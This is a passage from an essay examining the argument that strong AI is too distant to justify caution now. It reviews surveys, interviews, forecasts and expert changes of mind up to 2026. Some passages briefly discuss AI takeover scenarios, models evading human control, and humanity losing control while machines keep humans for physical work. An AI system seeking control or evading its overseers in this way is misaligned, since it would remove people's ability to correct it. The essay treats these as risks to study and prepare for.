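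The comparison with overpopulation on Mars fails for two reasons. A colony would fill slowly and its population could be counted, but there is no agreed way to measure how close strong AI is. Also, many AI researchers are deliberately trying to build strong AI, whereas overpopulation would be an unintended result of settling Mars. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that the field is more like a project to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe when they arrive.

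Yann LeCun described questions about the singularity as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". Scott Alexander quotes the remark in his 2015 Slate Star Codex review, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Ten years later, 42% of Field's participants agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about.

The US government adopted a version of the argument in October 2016. In the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a committee of the National Science and Technology Council accepted what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The committee also saw a "broad chasm" between general AI and existing systems, which did specific jobs such as translation or image recognition, and it noted that decades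 of attempts to bridge it by extending such systems had made little headway. If that was right, improving a translation system did little to bring strong AI closer. In a footnote, however, the committee said expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away. Since 2030 was only 14 years off, "at least decades" described the middle of expert opinion and left out the early end.

The committee also made an argument that doesn't depend on when strong AI arrives. It said the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified, because the best preparation for speculative risks was to address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and fund some research on later ones. This is sensible to the extent that the problems overlap. Engineers learn something about AI safety by getting a self-driving car to behave predictably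 on unfamiliar streets, but since the car doesn't conceal its plans or resist correction, they don't learn how to handle a system that does.

Ng remained sceptical, writing of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. By then his scepticism did not have to depend on strong AI being far off, because someone can think the fears are overhyped however soon they expect it to arrive.

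### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the question with a survey. In March 2016 AAAI sent it anonymously on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), its one question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 fellows who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

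Etzioni hadn't asked the fellows whether they considered superintelligence a threat. He based the headline on the poll by treating 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and assuming that nobody regards something that distant as a threat. One of the 54 people who chose "more than 25 years" was Stuart Russell, who had been warning about the risk in public for two years. In a reply in the same magazine, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They also pointed out that Bostrom, Etzioni's main target, expected human-level AI later than did most of the researchers Bostrom had surveyed. Bostrom states explicitly in his book that his argument doesn't require a breakthrough to be near.

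Bostrom also asked how human-level AI would affect humanity, which Etzioni did not. In his survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that it would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell compared AI with climate change, whose worst effects are also decades away. By Etzioni's logic, people should ignore those effects too. The comparison shows that a distant danger can still be a danger, but it doesn't show that AI calls for early action. Carbon dioxide emitted today stays in the atmosphere and makes the later problem worse, whereas people who make the argument from distance deny that today's AI research adds to a later problem in the same way. Dafoe and Russell also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less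 than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that eminent scientists can be wrong about what is coming, but not how often they are.

Etzioni's published response was friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "not a threat", and said only that time would tell.

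### Vael Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, which gives a better view than a one-question poll of how researchers connect their timelines to their conduct. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. About two-thirds worked only in universities, and many were doctoral students.

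Gates described AI systems general enough to replace every current human job, such as an AI chief executive or an AI scientist, and asked whether they would ever exist and when. Seventy-three people (75%) said at some point in the interview that they would. Of these, 32% expected them within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% after more than 200 years, while 28% gave a very wide range. These percentages total more than 100 because some people gave more than one answer. Another 21 people said such systems would never exist. Only about a quarter of all interviewees named a date within 50 years, so the premise that strong AI is far off had a great deal of support in early 2022.

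Gates then asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five of the 97 called it valid at some point, and 40 never did. At least 18 of the 55 also called it invalid at some point, evidently because they were working out their opinion as they talked. People who rejected the argument often expected normal development to solve the problem, or testing to catch it before release. Others said humans have alignment problems too.

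Gates also asked some of the interviewees whether they would work on alignment. Of the 51 who gave a clear answer, 35 said no or turned out to mean other kinds of safety work, 13 were interested under certain conditions, and three were already doing it. The 13 mostly wanted to learn more, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Those who were not interested said it wasn't their problem, since they had other priorities, skills and positions. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first, and some felt too far from the forefront of the relevant research to be much use.

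Sixty-eight percent of the researchers who had called the argument valid didn't want to work on alignment, compared with 69% of those who hadn't. The second group had only 13 people, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, this is about the most direct evidence available that a researcher can concede the danger of misaligned AI without feeling that it bears on their own work.

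The researchers rarely cited AGI's distance among their reasons. This is partly because Gates tended to skip the question with people who thought AGI would never come or who rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them. These people would have been the most likely to say that the problem was too remote. Among those who answered, people who expected AGI later were less interested in alignment work. All three people already working on it expected AGI within 50 years, and those who thought AGI was more than 200 years away were about as uninterested as those who thought it impossible. So timelines seem to affect what researchers are willing to do, even when the reasons they give are skills and priorities.

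In late July 2022 Gates e-mailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. During the interview, all 12 had either turned down the idea of doing alignment research or not given a clear answer, which is a good reason not to rely much on what researchers say they would do. But the replies were only yes-or-no answers to someone the respondents had met and perhaps liked, and Gates did not ask how large the new actions were. The coding of the interviews was also rough, since one person did most of it and nobody checked it systematically.

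### Whether weaker systems could cause a catastrophe

Ng thought job losses were a bigger worry than extinction and that AI's creators should take responsibility for them. The critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also want attention on other harms, namely discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Ng and these critics can set extinction aside on the grounds that strong AI is far off, but that doesn't exempt present research from all restriction, because the harms they care about come from present research.

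For existential risk in particular, the second premise is true only if no system short of strong AI could cause extinction or a permanent disaster. A system that was far better than any human at designing viruses but hopeless at most other work would not count as strong AI, yet it could help a small group start a pandemic. Wiener's war-games machine could also cause a disaster without general intelligence if it were given an important job and the wrong measure of success.

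A permanent tyranny might be possible with even less capable AI. A secret police force would benefit greatly from software that recognises faces, transcribes telephone calls and picks out dissenters, and researchers work on each of these as an ordinary narrow application. It's doubtful that such software could make a dictatorship permanent, because dictatorships also fall for reasons that surveillance doesn't remove, such as quarrels among their leaders. But Hinton predicted roughly this outcome in 2015, even though he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070.

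Seventeen of the researchers Gates interviewed volunteered that misuse of AI worried them more than misalignment. Someone defending the argument from distance could reply that misuse calls for laws on how people use AI, not limits on research. That is partly right, since a ban on political surveillance would do more to prevent such surveillance than a ban on computer vision would. But laws are a poor defence once a dangerous method is public and cheap to use, and whoever publishes the method decides whether that happens.

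The premise is most plausible when the feared catastrophe is an AI system taking control from humanity. To do that against opposition, a system would probably have to be good at planning, persuasion, computer security and much else, which comes close to the definition of strong AI. David McAllester, a machine-learning researcher in Chicago who had also sat on the AAAI panel, thought that even the early stages of AGI would be safe. Researchers can reasonably believe that the danger will come late only if they fear a takeover and do not also worry about engineered pandemics or lasting dictatorship.

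### Whether present research brings strong AI closer

One person's contribution to strong AI is tiny. Suppose that 100,000 researchers, all equally productive, will take 40 years to build it. That is roughly the size of the field, judging by the UCL team's list of authors. The project takes four million researcher-years in total, so a year of one person's work brings strong AI closer by

40 years / 4,000,000 ≈ 5 minutes.

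A researcher who resigned would delay strong AI by at most five minutes a year, and by less if a colleague took over the work. But by the same arithmetic, the 100,000 researchers together account for all 40 years, so they can't conclude that AI research has nothing to do with the arrival of strong AI. The third premise is therefore nearly true of most individual researchers but false of the field. It can excuse one person from resigning, but it doesn't show that a rule for everyone would be pointless.

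Researchers are not equally productive, and it's hard to tell in advance whose work will matter. In 2017 a team at Google published a new design for neural networks, the transformer, and tested it mainly on translation. It became the basis of nearly all large language models, including those that companies now present as steps towards AGI. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was working on speech recognition in Ng's group at Baidu at about the time Ng made the Mars comparison. He has said in interviews that he first noticed there how dependably neural networks improve with more data and computing power. Developers have relied on that regularity ever since, although neither the transformer nor the speech recognition project was an attempt to build strong AI.

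Whether to restrict a piece of work should depend on how much it contributes to strong AI and whether the benefits of delay would outweigh the harms of restriction. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that progress in AI depends heavily on hardware, and at least a little on programming languages, operating systems and networks. If every contribution to strong AI were a reason for restriction, the restrictions would cover most of computing, including the manufacture of graphics chips for video games.

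The third premise also includes the claim that present research doesn't determine what strong AI will be like. Ng believed this because he thought strong AI would need different algorithms, and many researchers agree with him. Only 27% of Field's participants thought that existing methods can produce AGI. If a future breakthrough replaces today's methods, their faults may disappear with them. But the field could still pass on its data centres, its publishing habits, companies with investors to satisfy, and the assumption that a laboratory may release whatever it builds.

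The argument is much more convincing when it comes from a specialist in a narrow application. A researcher might, for example, adapt an existing neural network to find tumours in scans from a particular hospital. The work gives the hospital a useful tool and gives other researchers a data set and perhaps a technique for handling blurred images. Someone may later find a general use for the technique, but that is unlikely, and patients benefit in the meantime. Asking this researcher to stop because of existential risk would deprive patients of a substantial benefit and do almost nothing to reduce the risk.

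Someone who trains the most capable models at a frontier laboratory is in a different position. These models are meant to be good at everything. The laboratory uses what it learns from training each one to build a larger one, and a visible success attracts money and prompts competitors to build their own. Frontier laboratories also employ relatively few people for their influence, so one employee may bring AGI forward by much more than five minutes. Most importantly, several of these companies say they intend to build AGI, and an executive who has presented a model to investors as a step towards AGI can't consistently deny that it brings AGI closer.

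### Whether precautions can wait

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change its course easily, but they can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive. City governments could have regulated cars quite easily in 1900 if they had known what traffic, smog and suburbs would be like, but by the time they knew, in 1960, they had built their cities around cars.

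The Collingridge dilemma counts against waiting until strong AI is close. By then companies may depend on AI for their revenue, governments for their defence and everyone else for their daily work. A developer that has let people download a model can't get the copies back. *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper, accepts that current technology is a long way from human-level intelligence but still calls for work to begin now, because the stakes are too high for trial and error. The other half of the dilemma supports the sceptics, because precautions designed before anyone knows what strong AI will look like may not suit the system that is eventually built.

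Early safety research can target designs that developers end up not using. When asked about AI risk on Reddit, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested that Gödel machines might offer a way to shape superintelligence. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after it has proved that the change is good by the standard it started with, so its designers would get one chance to choose the right standard. Developers don't build today's leading systems that way. They adjust billions of numbers until a network gives good answers, without proving anything about the result. A researcher who had spent the 2000s perfecting safeguards for self-proving programs would have had to start again.

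Early work isn't always wasted, though. Wiener's 1960 point that people must put the purpose they really want into the machine applies to modern neural networks, which he knew nothing about. Some preparation hardly depends on the design, and would still be useful if researchers abandoned neural networks. For example, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence* recommends regular conferences between policymakers, academics and industry, plans for various scenarios, and investment in better forecasting.

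How long precautions take matters as much as how long strong AI takes. Biologists in the 1970s could wait until recombinant DNA existed before starting on precautions, because they needed only two years to get from a public letter to federal guidelines. But microbiologists already knew how to contain dangerous organisms in a laboratory, and nobody yet knows how to keep control of a machine that plans better than its operators. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicts that human-level AI will arrive later than most AI scientists expect, but argues that work should start anyway because a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination.

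An invented example shows how this can be reasonable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that strong AI will arrive in 10 years, a 20% chance in 20, a 30% chance in 40 and a 40% chance in 80. The median arrival is 40 years away, which sounds like plenty of time. Suppose also that precautions take 15 years to develop. They will be ready in year 15 if people start now and in year 30 if people wait 15 years.

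| Strong AI arrives in | Chance | If work starts now | If work starts in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | Too late | Too late |
| 20 years | 20% | In time | Too late |
| 40 years | 30% | In time | In time |
| 80 years | 40% | In time | In time |
| **Chance of being too late** | | **10%** | **30%** |

Waiting to start work on precautions triples the chance that they will come too late, from 10% to 30%, even though strong AI will probably not arrive until long after they are ready. The increase comes from the 20% chance that strong AI arrives after precautions started now would be ready but before delayed ones are. The median arrival date is therefore the wrong basis for deciding whether to wait. If strong AI were known for certain to be 40 years away, work on precautions could wait 15 or even 25 years at no risk.

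The sceptics' point about wasted work changes the result a good deal. Suppose that early work proves usable only one time in four, and that otherwise people have to redo it from year 15. Starting now is still too late if strong AI arrives in 10 years. If it arrives in 20, starting now is too late three times out of four. The total is

10% + (3/4 × 20%) = 25%,

compared with 30% for waiting. Starting now still does better, but by 5 percentage points where it was 20 before. In general, the benefit of an early start is the chance that the early work is usable multiplied by the chance that strong AI arrives in the period when only an early start would have been in time.

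If precautions instead take 40 years, which is nearer to what the two writers for the World Economic Forum had in mind, starting now is too late in 30% of cases and starting in 15 years is too late in 60%. Someone with Ng's timeline might give only a 1% chance that strong AI arrives between years 15 and 30. If early work is usable one time in four, starting now would then help in 0.25% of cases. If an unprepared world had a 10% chance of extinction, and preparation would remove that risk, starting now would still save about two million lives on average, out of a population of eight billion. This would justify paying a fair number of researchers, but not shutting down a field that also saves lives.

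The example assumes that waiting means doing nothing for 15 years, whatever happens. A sensible person would watch for signs and start sooner if strong AI seemed to be approaching. If a reliable sign appeared 15 years before strong AI, waiting for it would be no worse than starting now. For strong AI arriving in year 20, the sign would appear in year 5 and the precautions would be ready just in time. So the claim that precautions can wait depends on whether such a sign exists and whether researchers would agree that they had seen it.

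Around the time of the AAAI panel, McAllester suggested a way to tell that strong AI was getting closer. According to an account that Alexander quotes, he expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful. Later, a computer would be able to improve itself repeatedly. Chatbots have arguably passed the first milestone, but the field did not agree beforehand to start acting at that point, and after each new ability, researchers can still say that the alarming one is yet to come. A researcher who intends to act when strong AI gets closer should therefore write down now what would count as "closer".

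### What the two sides wanted in 2015

In 2015, most people who worried about AI agreed with the sceptics that research should not be banned. Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that the sceptics also constantly argued that human-level AI was nowhere near and that there was no obvious path to it. Alexander, who was on the worried side, agreed, and said the movement's leaders did too. He noted that Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, the outgoing head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the dangers of superintelligence, had significantly later timelines than the scientists Bostrom had surveyed. He concluded that the two sides disagreed about "when we should start preparing", not about when human-level AI would come.

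Even that difference was often small. LeCun thought an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far in the future, but said that people should still think about it, design precautions and set up ethics panels like those biology had before genetic engineering was widespread. He added that "we have quite a bit of time". Horvitz said that expecting one of his virtual receptionists to take over the world was like expecting a kite to turn into a jumbo jet, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small. Alexander thought the real disagreement was about how suddenly AI might advance. Someone who expects gradual progress can deal with problems as they come up, while someone who thinks a machine might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time wants them solved beforehand.

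Alexander wasn't neutral, and he chose the worried researchers on his list because they had made strong statements. His account still helps to explain why people found it so comfortable to argue that strong AI was far off. That is a good argument against stopping AI research, because stopping decades too early would give up decades of benefits for very little safety. But safety work takes so few resources that it is worth doing even when strong AI is probably far away, so the argument is a poor reason to oppose it. In 2015 people often used the argument as if someone had proposed a ban, but the usual proposal was for a few capable people to start on the problem.

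## Whether researchers still think strong AI is far off

In 2015, both people who worried about AI and people who didn't thought human-level AI was far off. Far fewer researchers would say so now. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey, and by 2042 in the one published in September 2026. But the date depends heavily on what counts as strong AI and on who is answering, and a researcher who wants it to be many decades away can still cite a respectable forecast.

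### What the AI Impacts dates mean

AI Impacts told respondents to consider when machines that outdo people at every task would be feasible, not when anyone would adopt them, and to ignore tasks like jury service where being human is the point. Respondents to the latest survey answered in December 2024, so, as Portfolio notes, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. If the forecast had simply receded with time, the wait would have stayed at 45 years, though 18 years does look suspiciously like the couple of decades that AI forecasters have a reputation for always predicting.

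The largest shift came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also widened its sample from two conferences to six venues in 2023, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says this had no notable effect on opinion. Respondents seem to have revised their general sense of the pace more than their views on particular abilities. Their date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while their dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of those moved later.

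AI Impacts calculated these years, and a typical respondent did not write any of them down. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The result also depends on how the question is asked. In 2023, the 50% date was 34 years away for the half of respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, but 17 years away for those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years.

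The answer moves even further when AI Impacts asks about occupations. The 50% date for when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the latest one, which is still 56 years after the date for every task. This seems to make little sense, because a job is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

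Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instructions. They most often named computer and mathematical jobs as among the last to be automated (91 answers), ahead of healthcare and management. AI researchers apparently think work like their own is especially hard to automate, although they may have named it just because they know it best.

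In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi finds other answers impossible to reconcile. Respondents gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans two years after high-level machine intelligence, which by definition already does everything better than people. Many respondents were probably picturing something weaker than the definition. If so, 2042 is their date for a machine that is very good at most things, and they would expect the machine AI Impacts described to arrive later.

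### Other forecasts and why they disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, gets later dates from a broader group. The experts in its monthly surveys, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), include economists and technologists as well as computer scientists. In April and May 2026, the Institute asked them about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

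The 2050 estimate assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes AGI sound closer than the panel expects. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Medians from a panel can't be multiplied this exactly, but the typical expert on this panel evidently thinks AGI in that sense is more likely than not to come after 2050 or not at all.

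Volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus give much earlier dates. As of 26 July 2026, they forecast a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Metaculus uses specific tests to settle both questions. The harder set includes a long conversation with judges who are trying to identify the machine, and a robot that assembles a model car. A system could pass all of these tests and still be worse at law than a good lawyer.

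The AI Futures Project relies more on extrapolation than on polling. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research in 2027. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of task AI can complete is doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, small differences in the chosen threshold hardly change the forecast date, which depends mostly on whether the trend continues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power generally fall in the 2030s.

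| Forecast | Who answered | What has to exist | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Authors at six AI venues | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Authors at six AI venues | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Experts from several fields | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
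| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 volunteers | A system that passes a demanding set of tests, one of them physical | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,800 volunteers | A system that passes an easier set of tests | August 2028 |

Researchers usually give earlier dates for strong AI when it is defined more loosely. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and the median answer was between 2040 and 2050. Three years later, AI Impacts asked about every task and got 2061. Conference authors asked about every task now give roughly the date that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave for most professions.

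Forecasts depend as much on who answers as on the definition. Metaculus doesn't require forecasters to have relevant expertise, and people who find AI exciting are presumably more likely to take part. Even within AI Impacts' 2023 sample, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest did. According to Portfolio, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do.

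### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

In 2015, Hinton expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. In the spring of 2023, he told The New York Times that he had thought it was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer thought so. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports the explanation he gave at a conference two days after the interview appeared. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the human brain. But models like GPT-4 were starting to reason with common sense, and they held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person in far fewer connections. This suggested to Hinton that the machines might have a better way of learning.

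His other reason was that many copies of a model can run on different machines, and "whenever one learns anything, all the others know it". A person who has learned quantum mechanics can teach it to others only slowly and painfully. This was just as true in 2015, so it can't by itself have changed his timeline. GPT-4 seems to have convinced him that digital networks could be good enough for the advantage to matter. He also had to give up the assumption that building a machine to match the brain would require understanding the brain first, or at least take as long as understanding it.

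Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reports that in 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50%. He gave no time limit for that figure, so the two are compatible. Anyone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036 must also think there is at least a 10% chance that dangerously capable AI will arrive by then.

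Yoshua Bengio had also expected strong AI to be a long way off. In a TED talk he said that researchers had expected AI to take "decades or centuries", but it might now be only a few years away. The command of language in systems like ChatGPT changed his mind. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that the leap had surprised him, because it had become hard to tell whether one was dealing with a person or a machine. If Anyone Builds It quotes him saying the same year that he had been asking people to convince him not to worry, but nobody had. He didn't claim to know how much time was left. In March 2026 he told the Canadian House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon".

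Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had informal expectations rather than formal forecasts. When the new models exceeded those expectations, both men concluded that they had underestimated the pace of progress. That is a sensible reason to expect strong AI sooner, but it doesn't establish when it will arrive. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, looked at the same models and wasn't persuaded.

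### What AI could do by 2026

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of task at which a model fails half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it estimated this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, although a later correction cut its recent figures by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. These are mostly software tasks with a clear test of success, and a model that fails half the time needs a lot of checking.

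Scores on hard benchmarks also rose quickly. On the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported that month. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September under the standard test conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes the scores, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

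*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, compared with seconds in 2023, but still have many weaknesses. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", but *Help Net Security* reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

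AI is improving more gradually at ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to just over 70% in the summer of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Success here means "minimally sufficient" quality, a much lower standard than outperforming the best professionals.

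The 2023 survey allows a rough check on how well researchers forecast. They expected it to take 22 years, until 2045, for a machine to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, and 27 years for one to solve famous open problems. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, and warned that the others might contain errors. Mathematicians will need time to judge them. But the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) had already reported that people were using AI to answer problems left unsolved for decades, so 2045 looks far too late. Mathematics may be a special case, since a machine can practise on problems whose answers it can check itself. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating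 progress.

### The remaining sceptics

LeCun still says that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as *Alliancy* reported in September 2026. He thinks that a system trained mainly on text learns too little about how the physical world works to plan in it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks become unreliable when a problem differs from what they saw in training. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that Astra might begin the AGI era, Marcus disputed that it was AGI, according to Insider.gr's account of a *Bloomberg* report. The evidence so far supports both of them more on reliability than on capability, because AI systems keep beating benchmarks but still need people to step in.

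Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. That forecast made him a sceptic by the standards of his industry, though in 2015 it would have been one of the most alarming in the field.

Many less famous researchers doubt the current methods too. In a survey for AAAI's 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Playtech reports that in the small Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% thought current methods were enough.

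However, researchers can doubt the current method and still expect AGI soon. In the same poll, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, for a total of 66%. Another question found that 52.4% thought AGI needs a breakthrough. Those shares add up to 118%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 18% of these researchers, about 19 people, said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it exists or will within five years. Presumably they expect the breakthrough soon. Someone who agrees with LeCun about language models therefore still has to explain why finding a better method would take decades, when far more people are now looking for one, with far more money.

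### Who can still say that strong AI is many decades away

Many researchers at the frontier laboratories do not think strong AI is far off. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2023 that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive "this decade". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard way of training models on human feedback, saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These researchers chose to speak out, and their colleagues may be less worried.

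Interviews with less prominent researchers suggest that views differ between companies and universities. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of frontier laboratories and nine academics. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to autonomous AI developer, but the academics were more sceptical that explosive growth would follow. The team invited 182 people and found some participants through its own contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of the arguments researchers make than of how many hold each view.

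Laboratory staff may expect strong AI sooner because they know more. Seventeen of the 25 thought companies would increasingly keep their best research systems for internal or government use. If so, outsiders would be forecasting from old models. But people who think AGI is close are also more likely to join a company trying to build it, and once they join, their colleagues and shares reinforce the belief. Both explanations are probably partly true.

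At most a minority of academics now think strong AI is many decades away. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a smaller 2024 survey in which 63% of AI researchers expected AGI within 20 years. Only 12.7% of the Cybernews respondents put superintelligence more than 25 years away, compared with about two-thirds of the AAAI fellows in Etzioni's 2016 poll. The samples are too different for an exact comparison, but sampling is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

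The claim that strong AI is far off is strongest under the most demanding definitions. Someone who means the automation of every occupation can cite a forecast of 2098. That date gives only limited support for treating the danger as distant, because much of the danger doesn't require machines that can do everything. Hinton remarked in 2023 that an AI might keep people around for a while "to keep the power stations running". In that scenario, humanity has already lost control while some physical jobs still need humans.

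The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives more useful support to the premise that strong AI is far off, because its definition of AGI leaves out physical work and its experts still lean towards a date after 2050. A researcher can reasonably agree with them. But they also give AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars works only if that chance is close to zero.

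## Other reasons researchers give for continuing

Many researchers who expect strong AI soon keep working on it, so they must have reasons other than believing it is far off. These include motives, such as curiosity and pay, and arguments that continuing is right, or at least no worse than stopping. Long interviews are the best source on motives because they give people time to talk about what they enjoy and what they avoid thinking about.

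### Fifteen interviews with AI and biotechnology researchers

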